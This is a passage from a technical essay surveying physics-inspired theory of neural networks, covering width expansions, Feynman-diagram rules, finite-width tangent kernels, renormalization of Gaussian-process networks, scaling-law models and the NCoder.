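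At $\ell=50$ and $N=100$, the average of $q$ over networks is exactly 1, but it poorly predicts the value for any one network. The logarithm of $q$ has a mean of about −0.5 and a variance of about 1. Half of the networks have $q$ below about 0.6, and one in forty has $q$ above 4.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* is organised around this ratio. When the ratio is near zero, the infinite-width description is adequate, but the network is not deep in any useful sense. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction in $1/N$ should give accurate predictions. When it is large, networks vary so much from one random start to another that no effective description exists. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin think most practical networks have a reasonably small ratio. They also find that residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, extend the usable range to deeper networks.

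### Counting powers of the width

For more complicated averages, working out the power of $N$ by hand is tedious. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, replaced the work with drawing rules. For the linear network with one hidden layer, they amount to this:

1. Draw one dot for each factor of $f$ in the average.
2. Give every dot one line-end for its output weight $a$ and one for its hidden weight $w$, and join line-ends of the same type in pairs.
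3. Multiply by $1/\sqrt N$ for each dot and by $N$ for each closed loop.

The factor for loops comes from Wick's theorem. Two weights have a nonzero covariance only if they belong to the same neuron, so all dots on a loop refer to one neuron. Summing over the possible neurons gives a factor of $N$.

The diagram for $\langle f^2\rangle$ has two dots, joined by an $a$-line and a $w$-line into one loop, which gives $N\times(1/\sqrt N)^2 = 1$. For $\langle f^4\rangle$ there are four dots, with 3 ways to pair the $a$-lines and 3 ways to pair the $w$-lines, so there are 9 diagrams. In 3 of them the two pairings agree, and the diagram splits into two separate loops, so each of these diagrams contributes $N^2/N^2 = 1$. In the other 6, a single loop runs through all four dots, and each diagram contributes $N/N^2 = 1/N$. The total is $3+6/N$, which matches the direct calculation.

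In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden layers has two indices, one for each layer. Dyer and Gur-Ari therefore draw it as a double line, a notation Gerard 't Hooft introduced in particle physics, and count loops as before.

Training involves derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights, which physicists' diagrams do not normally contain. Dyer and Gur-Ari add a rule for them. If an average contains two derivatives with respect to the same weight, summed over all weights, the dots for those two derivatives must share a line. The tangent kernel is such a sum. Its average again gives a single loop and so stays of order 1 as $N$ grows.

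There is also a shortcut that needs no drawing. Group together the factors of $f$ that share derivatives. Suppose the average has $m$ factors, forming $n_e$ groups with an even number of members and $n_o$ groups with an odd number. The average is then at most of order $N^s$, with

$$s = n_e + \frac{n_o}{2} - \frac m2 .$$

The rate at which the tangent kernel changes during training, for example, involves four factors of $f$. Shared derivatives link three of them but not the fourth, so $s = 0 + 1 - 2 = -1$, and the kernel of a wide network changes at a rate of order $1/N$.

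Dyer and Gur-Ari proved this formula for linear networks of any depth, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth $\sigma$, and for ReLU networks, where $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, if all the inputs are equal. For other networks it is a conjecture. They tested it on untrained, fully connected networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 random starts at each width. For the average that governs the kernel's rate of change, the fitted exponents were −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh. In one other case, the linear and ReLU networks followed $1/N^2$ although the formula gives $1/N$, which is consistent with the conjecture because it states only an upper bound. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the rules to convolutional networks, including their skip connections and pooling layers.

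### From one layer to the next

An exponent shows how fast a correction falls with width, but not how large it is at a given width. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduces diagrams that also give the coefficients for fully connected networks at initialization. Each diagram expresses one layer's statistics in terms of the previous layer's.

Consider a single input, and let $z$ be a neuron's value before the function $\sigma$ acts on it. The weights have variance $C_W/N$, and for simplicity there are no additive constants (biases). At infinite width, the variance $K$ of the neurons in successive layers obeys

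$$K_{\ell+1} = C_W\,\langle\sigma(z)^2\rangle ,$$

where the average runs over a Gaussian $z$ with variance $K_\ell$. At finite width, let $V/N$ be the covariance between the squares of two neurons in the same layer. The fourth cumulant of one neuron is then $3V/N$.

Two diagrams determine $V$ to leading order. In one, both squares depend on the same neuron of the previous layer, which creates a new correlation. In the other, they depend on two different neurons that were already correlated, and the diagram passes that correlation on. Together they give

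$$V_{\ell+1} = C_W^2\left(\langle\sigma^4\rangle - \langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\right) + \chi^2\,V_\ell , \qquad \chi = \frac{C_W}{2}\left\langle\frac{d^2\sigma(z)^2}{dz^2}\right\rangle .$$

The first layer of neurons is exactly Gaussian, so the recursion begins with $V=0$. For the linear network with $C_W=1$, each further layer adds 2 to $V$, so the output after $\ell$ hidden layers again has excess kurtosis $6\ell/N$. For a ReLU network with $C_W=2$ and $K=1$, each further layer adds 5, and the excess kurtosis is $15\ell/N$. The nonlinear function changes the coefficient, but the expansion still depends on the ratio of depth to width.

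The factor $\chi$ determines whether deep networks are usable. In a linear network $\chi = C_W$. With $C_W=1.1$, the variance of the signal grows by a factor of 117 over 50 layers, and with $C_W=0.9$ it shrinks to half a per cent of its initial value. Practitioners avoid both by choosing the initial weights so that $\chi=1$, a setting known as criticality. Banta and colleagues show that the higher cumulants need no separate settings, at least for two large classes of networks, one of which includes ReLU and the other tanh. A small change in the cumulant of order $2k$ is multiplied by $\chi^k$ at each layer, so setting $\chi=1$ prevents exponential growth in all of them.

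Banta and colleagues describe the change from layer to layer as a renormalization flow, in which the quartic coupling is of order $1/N$ at every layer. They check the method algebraically, by showing that the diagrams reproduce the recursion for $V$ that Roberts, Yaida and Hanin had obtained by longer calculations.

### Corrections during training

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* treats training by expanding the trained network's output around its random starting weights,

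$$f(\theta^\star) = f(\theta) + (\theta^\star-\theta)\,\frac{df}{d\theta} + \frac12(\theta^\star-\theta)^2\,\frac{d^2f}{d\theta^2} + \dots$$

In general every term matters, but at infinite width only $f$ and its first derivative contribute. At order $1/N$, the second and third derivatives also contribute. All higher derivatives contribute at order $1/N^2$ or smaller.

The small linear network shows how the series closes. Let us train it on one input of length 1 with correct answer $y$, using gradient descent in very small steps on half the squared error. The output $f$ and the tangent kernel $\Theta$ then obey

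$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\Theta\,(f-y), \qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt} = -\frac{4f}{N}(f-y), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\!\left(\frac{4f}{N}\right) = -\frac{4\Theta}{N}(f-y).$$

Each equation contains a new quantity whose rate of change requires another equation. These quantities are, in order, $\Theta$, $4f/N$, $4\Theta/N$ and $16f/N^2$. To first order in $1/N$, one can set $16f/N^2$ to zero, so no further equations are needed. Dyer and Gur-Ari wrote down this hierarchy of equations for general networks and solved it to order $1/N$.

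This example also has an exact solution, because $\Theta^2 - 4f^2/N$ stays constant throughout training. If $f$ starts at 0 and $\Theta$ at its average value of 2, the kernel ends at $\sqrt{4+4y^2/N}$. For $N=100$ and $y=1$ that is 2.01, a change of half a per cent. For $y=10$ it is 2.83, while the first-order formula, $2+y^2/N$, gives 3. So for the expansion to stay accurate during training, the network needs a small ratio of depth to width and must also be able to reach the right answers without moving far from where it started. When the kernel changes a lot, researchers turn to mean-field methods.

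Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the predicted change of the kernel on networks that learned to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits. They trained each network for 1,024 steps on 1,000 images per class and averaged over 100 random starts. The change in the kernel fell as $1/N$, faster than an earlier theoretical bound of $1/\sqrt N$. Their derivation holds for a fixed training time and assumes that one may expand in training time before taking the width to infinity.

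Roberts, Yaida and Hanin find that going to order $1/N$ recovers representation learning. They also find that a trained, fully connected network depends on the learning algorithm at this order, but not at infinite width. They say they checked all their formulas numerically but left out the plots because readers can easily repeat the tests.

The theory requires the joint statistics of outputs, tangent kernels and higher derivatives at the start of training. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) gives rules for computing them in fully connected networks. The diagrams of Banta and colleagues rely on each layer being Gaussian given the previous one, which no longer holds when the tangent kernel is included, because it is quadratic in the weights. In the new diagrams, solid lines stand for neurons and dotted lines for the kernel's deviation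 from its average. The joint cumulant of two neurons and one kernel deviation, for example, is of order $1/N$ and splits into terms according to which neuron indices coincide. Each term has its own recursion from layer to layer.

Guillen and colleagues used these rules to show that criticality keeps the kernel's statistics from growing exponentially with depth, at every order in $1/N$. They also showed that the average of $\Theta(u,u)$ has no finite-width correction for functions such as ReLU, for which scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. The same is true of the linear example, where the kernel averages exactly 2 at any width. An individual network still differs from the average, typically by 0.2 at $N=100$, which is much more than the 0.01 change that training caused with $y=1$.

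Guillen and colleagues also wrote what is apparently the first code for the first-order corrections with several inputs. They compared the results with samples of up to a million untrained networks. In the fourth layer of networks with the smooth activation function GeLU, the corrected kernels followed the sampled averages down to widths of about 20. This is strong evidence for the formulas at initialization, but it does not test how well they predict a network after long training.

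### Two field theories for the same network

Physicists have attached field theories to networks in two ways. In one, Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, treat the output $f(u)$ as a field defined on the space of inputs. They propose a plausible action with a quadratic part from the kernel of the infinitely wide network and a small quartic term, whose coupling they determine by experiment.

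Their experiments used three types of untrained networks, each with one hidden layer. They fitted the quartic coupling to measured correlations among four outputs, then used it to predict correlations among six outputs and among four outputs at new inputs. The predictions held, and this one coupling was enough to correct the Gaussian theory to excellent accuracy.

This theory has an explicit regulator, which a commenter on *Renormalization Redux* found missing from the interpretability proposal. Some of the theory's integrals over inputs diverge, so Halverson and colleagues introduce a cutoff $\Lambda$. They calculate how the couplings must change with $\Lambda$ to keep the predictions the same, and their measured couplings changed as calculated. However, this cutoff limits the range of inputs and doesn't rank the features inside a network. Halverson and colleagues leave learning to later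 work, but they expect the method to apply to trained networks that remain nearly Gaussian.

Later work in this line has often gone in the opposite direction, using networks to construct theories for physics. *Neural Network Field Theory and the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) is one example, and it cites a paper on obtaining string theory from infinitely wide networks.

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, instead take the state of the neurons as the field and depth as time. They start from the update equation of a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, and treat ordinary feedforward networks as a special case. An auxiliary field forces the neurons to obey the equation, and averaging over random weights then produces the interactions. The action follows from the architecture, so there is no need to guess it or fit its couplings.

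In this theory the diagrams fall into families. "Cactus" diagrams contain closed loops in which any of the $N$ neurons can appear, and the resulting factors of $N$ cancel the factors of $1/N$ from the interactions. They therefore matter even at infinite width. For a signal that varies with frequency $\omega$ along the depth, each further loop multiplies the contribution by $\sigma_w^2/(\omega^2+\gamma^2)$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the weights and $\gamma$ the rate at which a neuron's state decays by itself. The loops form a geometric series with the sum

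$$\frac{1}{1-\sigma_w^2/(\omega^2+\gamma^2)} .$$

At $\omega=0$, the sum is 2 when $\sigma_w^2/\gamma^2 = 0.5$, rises to 10 at 0.9, and diverges at 1. "Mushroom" diagrams give the first finite-width correction, which is proportional to $T/N$ for a network of depth $T$ and width $N$, so the ratio of depth to width again controls the expansion.

In Grosvenor and Jefferson's calculation, finite width does not move the critical point, which is the best place to initialize a deep network. They advise scepticism about this result because the series breaks down at that point. They check the theory analytically by recovering the known condition for criticality at leading order. Their action, like that of Halverson and colleagues, describes random networks. It is the harder of the two to work with, but it shows where each interaction comes from.

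### Planar diagrams and scaling laws

Diagrams can also describe a trained model exactly if the model is simple enough. One example is a model of neural scaling laws, the observation that a model's error on new data often falls as a power of the number of its parameters or training examples. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) proposed it, and *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhang, 2024) solved it in full.

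The inputs are Gaussian with a large number $M$ of independent directions, whose variances fall as $\lambda_I \propto I^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The target outputs are a random linear function of the inputs. The model receives only $N$ random linear combinations of the input components, with $N<M$, and learns output weights $\theta$ from $T$ examples. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\gamma|\theta|^2$, where $\gamma$ (unrelated to the decay rate above) is the ridge parameter. The model is equivalent to a linear network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are fixed at random values.

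The best output weights have an explicit formula that contains the inverse of a random matrix. Expanding the inverse gives an infinite series of Gaussian averages, each with its own diagrams. Every closed loop contributes a factor proportional to $N$ or $T$. The diagrams with the most loops are the planar ones, which can be drawn on a page without crossing lines. When $N$ and $T$ grow together, all planar diagrams are equally important, so keeping only the first few isn't enough.

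As with the balloon diagrams for a single variable, a self-consistent equation sums them. With the random combinations scaled so that each coefficient has variance 1, it reads

$$\gamma = \Delta\,(N-D)(T-D), \qquad D = \sum_I\frac{\lambda_I}{\lambda_I+\Delta}.$$

The unknown $\Delta$ acts as a threshold, and $D$ is roughly the number of directions whose variance exceeds it. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, $D$ approaches the smaller of $N$ and $T$, so the model resolves about that many directions. The variance in the remaining directions falls as $\min(N,T)^{-\alpha}$, and so does the error. For $\alpha=1$, doubling the smaller number halves the error.

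Maloney, Roberts and Sully had solved the model for $\gamma\to0$ and relied on fits to estimate the lowest error that tuning $\gamma$ can achieve. Zhang's solution covers every $\gamma$. It predicts that swapping $N$ and $T$ leaves the average error unchanged if the answers contain no noise. This symmetry would explain why the two measured exponents are often similar. The solution also shows how the penalty removes the peak in the error near $N=T$, and it predicts that the best $\gamma$ follows a scaling law, which could help practitioners tune real models if the law holds for them.

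The solution describes only the training of the output weights in a linear model. The $N$ features are random combinations that never adapt to the data. Zhang notes that a model apparently doesn't need to learn representations to show scaling laws. This is a reason for caution in interpretability, since a theory can reproduce how a model's error falls with size without containing any learned features.

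### Averages over networks and one trained model

Interpretability researchers study one trained model at a time, whereas the diagrams for wide networks compute averages over random weights. Relabelling the neurons in a layer does not change the distribution of those weights. The cumulants of Banta and colleagues therefore depend only on which neuron indices coincide, so neurons 17 and 40 have the same statistics as neurons 3 and 99. In a trained language model, neuron 17 might respond to French text and neuron 40 to computer code, but averaging over random weights removes such differences.

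The training formulas come closer, because they can be evaluated from a particular network's starting weights. But they describe small departures from a random start, and a small ratio of depth to width does not guarantee that the departures stay small during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 0.008, yet its abilities came from training.

After training, the weights are fixed and only the inputs are still random, so a diagram of learned features would have to average over inputs instead of weights. Its lines would stand for particular features, and its couplings would have to come from the trained weights.

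## Removing directions that the data cannot teach

The expansion in $1/N$ measures how far a network is from Gaussian, but it provides no rule for which features a description can leave out. Training data can provide one, because a finite number of noisy examples determines only some of the directions in which a network's output could vary. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, integrate out the undetermined directions and calculate how this changes the problem for the remaining directions. "Wilsonian" refers to the physicist Kenneth Wilson, whose version of renormalization removes variables in thin shells.

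### Learnable and unlearnable modes

The calculation starts from an infinitely wide network, whose output is Gaussian with a fixed kernel. The kernel's eigenfunctions, or modes, play the part of features. Suppose that the network sees $n$ examples and that the answers contain random errors of variance $\sigma^2$. (This $\sigma^2$ has nothing to do with the nonlinear function $\sigma$.) Let $f_k$ be the coefficient of mode $k$ in the network's output and $y_k$ its coefficient in the true function. When $n$ and $\sigma^2$ are both large, the action is a sum of separate one-variable actions,

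$$S = \sum_k\left[\frac{f_k^2}{2\lambda_k} + \frac{n\,(f_k-y_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The first term describes the untrained network, and the second penalises disagreement with the data. Each piece is quadratic, so the average of $f_k$ lies at its minimum:

$$\langle f_k\rangle = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2/n}\;y_k .$$

The network learns a mode almost completely if $\lambda_k$ is far above $\sigma^2/n$, and learns half of it if $\lambda_k=\sigma^2/n$. If $\lambda_k$ is far below $\sigma^2/n$, the mode's coefficient stays near zero on average and keeps nearly all of its initial variance $\lambda_k$.

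For example, let $\lambda_k = 1/k^2$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$. The threshold is then 0.0001, the eigenvalue of mode 100. The network learns 99 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 100, 10 per cent of mode 300 and 1 per cent of mode 1,000.

For this class of networks, the number of examples and their noise justify a cutoff at $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$, which is the kind of regulator a commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked for.

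### The noise that discarded modes leave behind

Unlearnable modes still affect the learnable ones. Eigenfunctions are uncorrelated over the whole data distribution, but on a finite sample they overlap by chance. At each training input, the discarded modes add a random amount to the network's output. On average over inputs, its variance is the sum of their eigenvalues. The data cannot separate this contribution from errors in the answers, so the remaining modes behave as if the noise were

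$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2 = \sigma^2 + \sum_{k>k_c}\lambda_k ,$$

where $k_c$ is the last mode kept.

To derive this, Howard, Jefferson and colleagues average over all the training sets that the network might have received. That requires the average of $\ln Z$, which is hard to compute directly. They use the replica trick, a standard device from the physics of disordered materials, based on the identity

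$$\ln Z = \lim_{M\to0}\frac{Z^M-1}{M}.$$

One averages $M$ copies of the network that share a training set, and lets $M$ go to zero at the end. The resulting action contains an exponential of the squared error, which couples the modes. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues treat the values of the eigenfunctions at a random input as independent Gaussian variables. They remove a shell of modes whose total variance is much smaller than $\sigma^2$ and find that $\sigma^2$ rises by exactly that variance. They then repeat this step with further shells.

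In the example with $\sigma^2=0.1$, the modes beyond $k=100$ have a total variance of about 0.01, so the noise rises to 0.11. If the answers are less noisy, with $\sigma^2=0.001$, the cut moves to $k=1{,}000$, and the discarded variance of about 0.001 doubles the noise.

Doubling the noise also moves the threshold. With $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2=0.002$, the network learns less than half of every mode beyond 707, so the cut at 1,000 was too late. Removing modes shell by shell corrects this, because each step uses the current value of the noise. The procedure stops where $\lambda_{k_c}=\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2/n$, which in this example means

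$$\frac{1}{k_c^2} = \frac1n\left(\sigma^2+\frac1{k_c}\right).$$

For $\sigma^2=0.001$, the solution is $k_c=618$ and the noise is 0.0026. The derivation would fail if a single remaining eigenvalue became comparable to $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2$, but the threshold for learning is lower by a factor of $n$, so the procedure stops long before that happens.

A sharp cut also ignores the unlearned part of the modes that it keeps. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had derived an effective noise in 2021 that counts every mode in proportion to how much of it remains unlearned:

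$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2 = \sigma^2 + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2/n}{\lambda_k+\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2/n}.$$

The table compares the methods. Each cell gives the half-learned mode, followed by the effective noise.

| Method | $\sigma^2=0.1$ | $\sigma^2=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| ignore the discarded modes | 100; 0.100 | 1,000; 0.0010 |
| add their variance once | 95; 0.110 | 707; 0.0020 |
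| let the cut follow the noise | 95; 0.111 | 618; 0.0026 |
| count every mode by its unlearned part | 92; 0.117 | 486; 0.0042 |

The corrections are all small when the noise is strong. When the noise is weak, as in the last row, the sharp cut gives only about 60 per cent of the effective noise. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues note that their calculation reproduces the 2021 prediction if the discarded variance is replaced with a self-consistent average. They add a cutoff with a flow and a way to go beyond independent Gaussian features.

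The effective noise also changes how fast the error falls with more data. Let $\lambda_k$ and $y_k^2$ both fall as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The remaining error is roughly the sum of $y_k^2$ over the unlearned modes, $k>k_c$, which is proportional to $k_c^{-\alpha}$. With fixed noise, $k_c$ grows as $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, so the error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. If the answers contain no errors, the discarded modes are the only source of noise. Their variance is about $k_c^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, so the threshold condition gives $k_c=\alpha n$ and the error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=1$, halving the error takes four times as much data with fixed noise, but only twice as much when the answers contain no errors.

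The noiseless exponent agrees with the one from the planar diagrams in the solvable model of scaling laws. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues present their derivation as a heuristic because the approximation requires the effective noise to be larger than the error, and in the noiseless case the two are about the same size.

### Noise that depends on the input

A discarded mode $\phi_q$ adds variance $\lambda_q\phi_q(x)^2$ at input $x$, which equals $\lambda_q$ only on average. If $\phi_q^2$ tends to be large at the same inputs as the squares of the remaining modes, this uneven noise affects how the model learns those modes, because training gives less weight to the noisier inputs.

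Howard, Jefferson and colleagues calculate this effect for features that are nearly Gaussian, and for an example in which the remaining mode determines the discarded one. In this example, the input $x$ is a single standard normal variable. The kernel has two modes, $x$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ and $x^2-1$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_2$. The target function is $x^5-10x^3+15x$, which is uncorrelated with both modes, so standard theory predicts an average output of zero.

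Integrating out $x^2-1$ raises the noise at $x$ to $\sigma^2+\lambda_2(x^2-1)^2$. Inputs far from zero now count for less, and with the new weights the target is no longer uncorrelated with $x$. The network learns a straight line with slope

$$-\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\sigma^2/n}\cdot\frac{120\,\lambda_2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing 100 training points, with $\sigma^2=400$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, and the averaged predictions showed the calculated trend. The effect is tiny, though, since the slope cannot exceed 0.03 in size while the target has a standard deviation of about 11. The experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but on synthetic data chosen to isolate it. It was the only experiment in the paper's 2024 version. They added experiments on scaling laws when they revised the paper for journal publication in 2025.

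### Which interactions survive coarse-graining

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues remove modes but do not rescale the ones that remain, so they cannot classify couplings as relevant or irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the missing step. Greenspan and colleagues would later call the principle behind rescaling in networks unknown. In this paper it comes from an assumption about the data, namely that the spectra are power laws:

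$$\lambda_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad y_k^2\propto k^{-(1+\beta)} .$$

The theory describes wide networks trained by gradient descent with added random noise until they reach equilibrium. The variance $\sigma^2$ now measures the strength of this training noise, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume is large enough to make the overlaps on a finite sample negligible. The modes interact for another reason. With $\Delta_k=f_k-y_k$ for the error in mode $k$, the action contains an additional term

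$$n\,U\Big(\sum_k\Delta_k^2\Big)^2 ,$$

where the coupling $U$ can represent a finite-width correction or a quartic term in the training loss. It links every mode to every other, however far apart they are in the spectrum.

The effect of discarding modes follows from expanding the square. The cross term between kept and discarded modes is quadratic in the kept ones, so it changes the noise that they feel. To first order in $U$,

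$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2} = \frac1{\sigma^2} + 4U\sum_{k>k_c}\langle\Delta_k^2\rangle .$$

If $\sigma^2=4$, $U=0.05$ and the discarded modes have a total squared error of 0.8, the noise falls from 4 to $1/(0.25+0.16)\approx2.4$. In the calculation by Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, discarding modes raised the noise instead, because averaging over training sets produces a quartic term with a negative sign.

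Peraza Coppola and colleagues then relabel the modes. After removing those between $\Lambda/\ell$ and $\Lambda$, they multiply the remaining labels by $\ell$, so that the highest is $\Lambda$ again. Because the spectra are power laws, the quadratic part of the action keeps its form and only its parameters change. Let $r=n/\sigma^2$ at the start. In the simplest case, $\beta=1+\alpha$, the parameters obey

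$$\ell\frac{dr}{d\ell} = \beta r + 4\Lambda nU\left(d^2+\frac c\ell\right),\qquad
\ell\frac{dU}{d\ell} = 2\beta U - 2\Lambda nU^2\left(c\,d^2+\frac{c^2}{\ell}\right),$$

where $d$ and $c$ are the mean and variance of the error in the mode at the cutoff. The terms $\beta r$ and $2\beta U$ come from relabelling, and the rest from averaging over the removed modes. For other values of $\beta$, a third parameter tracks the overall size of the fluctuations. The averaging also creates interactions among six modes, of order $U^2$, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues neglect.

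The factors of $1/\ell$ have no counterpart in ordinary field theory, where a coupling grows or shrinks with a single exponent. Here the modes carry whole-number labels, and the fluctuations of different modes are uncorrelated, which weakens their effect by a factor of $\ell$ relative to the mean's. The influence of $U$ therefore scales between $\ell^{2\beta-1}$ and $\ell^{2\beta}$. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this range of exponents a scaling interval. A coupling is clearly relevant if the whole interval is positive and clearly irrelevant if it is all negative.

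By this test, almost every interaction is relevant to the coarse modes, and any exception must contain explicit negative powers of $k$. Few interactions can therefore be deleted as irrelevant to simplify a network. However, the flow runs only from the cutoff to the threshold for learning, and a larger training set brings the two closer together, so $U$ grows less. Networks with different values of $U$ therefore become more alike as $n$ increases, and all of them approach the Gaussian theory. This is the universality in the paper's subtitle.

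Convergence is slow. The loss per example has one part from the mean error and another from fluctuations, and each falls as a sum of powers of $1/n$. The table lists the exponents.

| Part of the loss | Gaussian theory | Corrections of order $U$ | Values for $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean error | $\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha}$ | $\frac{\alpha+\beta}{1+\alpha}$ and $\frac{2\beta}{1+\alpha}$ | 0.25; 0.42 and 0.50 |
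| fluctuations | $\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$ | $\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}$ and $\frac{\alpha+\beta}{1+\alpha}$ | 0.17; 0.33 and 0.42 |

With these values, the leading correction shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$ relative to the Gaussian part, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the deviations may be significant at any realistic $n$.

They checked the theory by simulating training for 50 million steps, with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.3$ and $U=0.05$. The flow equations predicted the mean error and the variance of each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or a first-order expansion in $U$. The remaining discrepancies were mostly in modes near the threshold, where fluctuations are strongest. Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the exponents only against numerical solutions of their own flow equations, which the exponents match for $n$ above about a million.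 This confirms the algebra but does not show that trained networks follow the exponents.

Another simulation used the flow to relate systems of different sizes. One network trained on 1,000 examples with $\sigma^2\approx3.98$, which puts the threshold at mode 100. Training on 500 examples with the same settings gave larger errors. In the Gaussian theory, halving $\sigma^2$ along with $n$ would restore the earlier accuracy, because only their ratio matters. When the interaction is present, the flow equations give corrected values of both $\sigma^2$ and $U$, and a network trained on 500 examples with those values reproduced the errors of the larger system. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this an artificial form of hyperparameter transfer, the practice of tuning a small model to find good settings for a large one. It works because the noise is strong enough to prevent overfitting, a regime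 in which the theory cannot distinguish training error from test error.

### Fisher information as a cutoff

A cutoff on kernel modes acts on functions of the input. Bayesian renormalization applies a similar cutoff to the weights, or more generally to the parameters of any probability distribution. *Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) proposed the method, and *Bayesian RG flow in neural network field theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2025) applied it to networks.

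The scale comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted distribution $p$ reacts to a change in the parameters $\theta$:

$$I_{ij} = \left\langle \frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial\ln p}{\partial\theta_j}\right\rangle .$$

If the parameters shift by a small amount $\delta$, the relative entropy between the old and new distributions, a measure of how easily data could tell them apart, is approximately

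$$D \approx \frac12\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j .$$

Howard, Klinger and colleagues treat models as indistinguishable when their relative entropy is below a cutoff $\Lambda$. Along a direction with Fisher information $I$, shifts smaller than $\sqrt{2\Lambda/I}$ produce indistinguishable models. Raising $\Lambda$ removes more directions, starting with those of lowest Fisher information.

Some directions in parameter space have zero Fisher information. In a linear network that computes $a\,w\,x$, doubling $a$ and halving $w$ leaves every output unchanged, so ignoring that direction loses nothing. Removing a direction with low but nonzero information, however, can substantially change the output on rare inputs. Suppose a model computes $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with noise of variance 1, where $x_1$ has mean square 1 and $x_2$ has mean square 0.0001. The Fisher information is then 1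 for $\theta_1$ and 0.0001 for $\theta_2$. At $\Lambda=0.005$, the description resolves $\theta_1$ to within 0.1 but $\theta_2$ only to within 10, so it may replace $\theta_2=3$ with zero. If $x_2$ equals 1 on one input in ten thousand and 0 otherwise, this replacement changes the output on that input by 3.

For a lazy network, this cutoff and the one on kernel modes can be made to coincide. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers, the Fisher matrix is

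$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left\langle\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\right\rangle ,$$

where the average runs over inputs. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the tangent kernel divided by $\sigma^2$. If each weight starts with variance 1, then $n$ examples determine a direction once $nI$ exceeds 1, which is the same as $\lambda>\sigma^2/n$.

Outside the lazy regime, the Fisher matrix has the advantage that it is defined for any trained model with a smooth output distribution. It requires neither a Gaussian starting point nor a notion of distance between neurons. Howard, Klinger and colleagues argue that this makes it especially suitable for neural networks. Each value of the cutoff gives a coarse-grained distribution over weights, and therefore a distribution over output functions, so changing the cutoff produces a flow of field theories.

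Berman, Klinger and Stapleton also offer a physical reading of the cutoff. In particle physics, how precisely experiments can distinguish theories depends on the highest energy they can reach, and in that setting Bayesian renormalization coincides with ordinary renormalization. They applied their scheme to a simple neural network and confirmed that it orders the parameters by how much information they carry. This ranking does not by itself interpret the network, because a single direction can mix weights from every layer and need not correspond to a feature that a person would recognise.

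### Rebuilding images from their correlations

A description can also discard detail from the statistics of the data. *NCoder* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2024) modifies an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few internal variables and reconstructs the input from them. In the NCoder, these variables must be correlation functions of the data, so their meaning is known in advance rather than determined by training, as it normally is.

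The NCoder treats an image as a random draw from a field theory on a grid, in which each pixel $x_i$ is the value of the field at one point. The one-point function $\langle x_i\rangle$ is the average image. The two-point function $\langle x_ix_j\rangle$ records which pixels tend to be bright together, and the three-point function $\langle x_ix_jx_k\rangle$ does the same for triples. The network generates new images from a chosen set of these functions. Berman and colleagues compare this to constructing a theory's action order by order with Feynman diagrams. A theory is perturbatively renormalizable if a finite number of couplings is enough to make predictions. They suggest that a dataset has the corresponding property if a finite number of correlation functions contains all the information needed to generate it.

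Greenspan and colleagues tested the NCoder on MNIST. A classifier could correctly identify generated digits when the NCoder used only the first three correlation functions. They take this as empirical evidence that MNIST is, in some sense, perturbatively renormalizable. They also suggest comparing the NCoder, which compresses statistics of the data, with Fisher renormalization, which compresses parameters, to learn what determines which scales of structure a model keeps.

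Correct classification is a lenient test, because a generated 3 can be recognisable even if the generator misses rare ways of writing a 3 or produces too little variety. The number of statistics also grows quickly with the order. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 308,000 distinct two-point values and 81 million three-point values. A layer as wide as GPT-3's, with 12,288 neurons, would have about 309 billion three-point values, so any practical version has to select a small subset.

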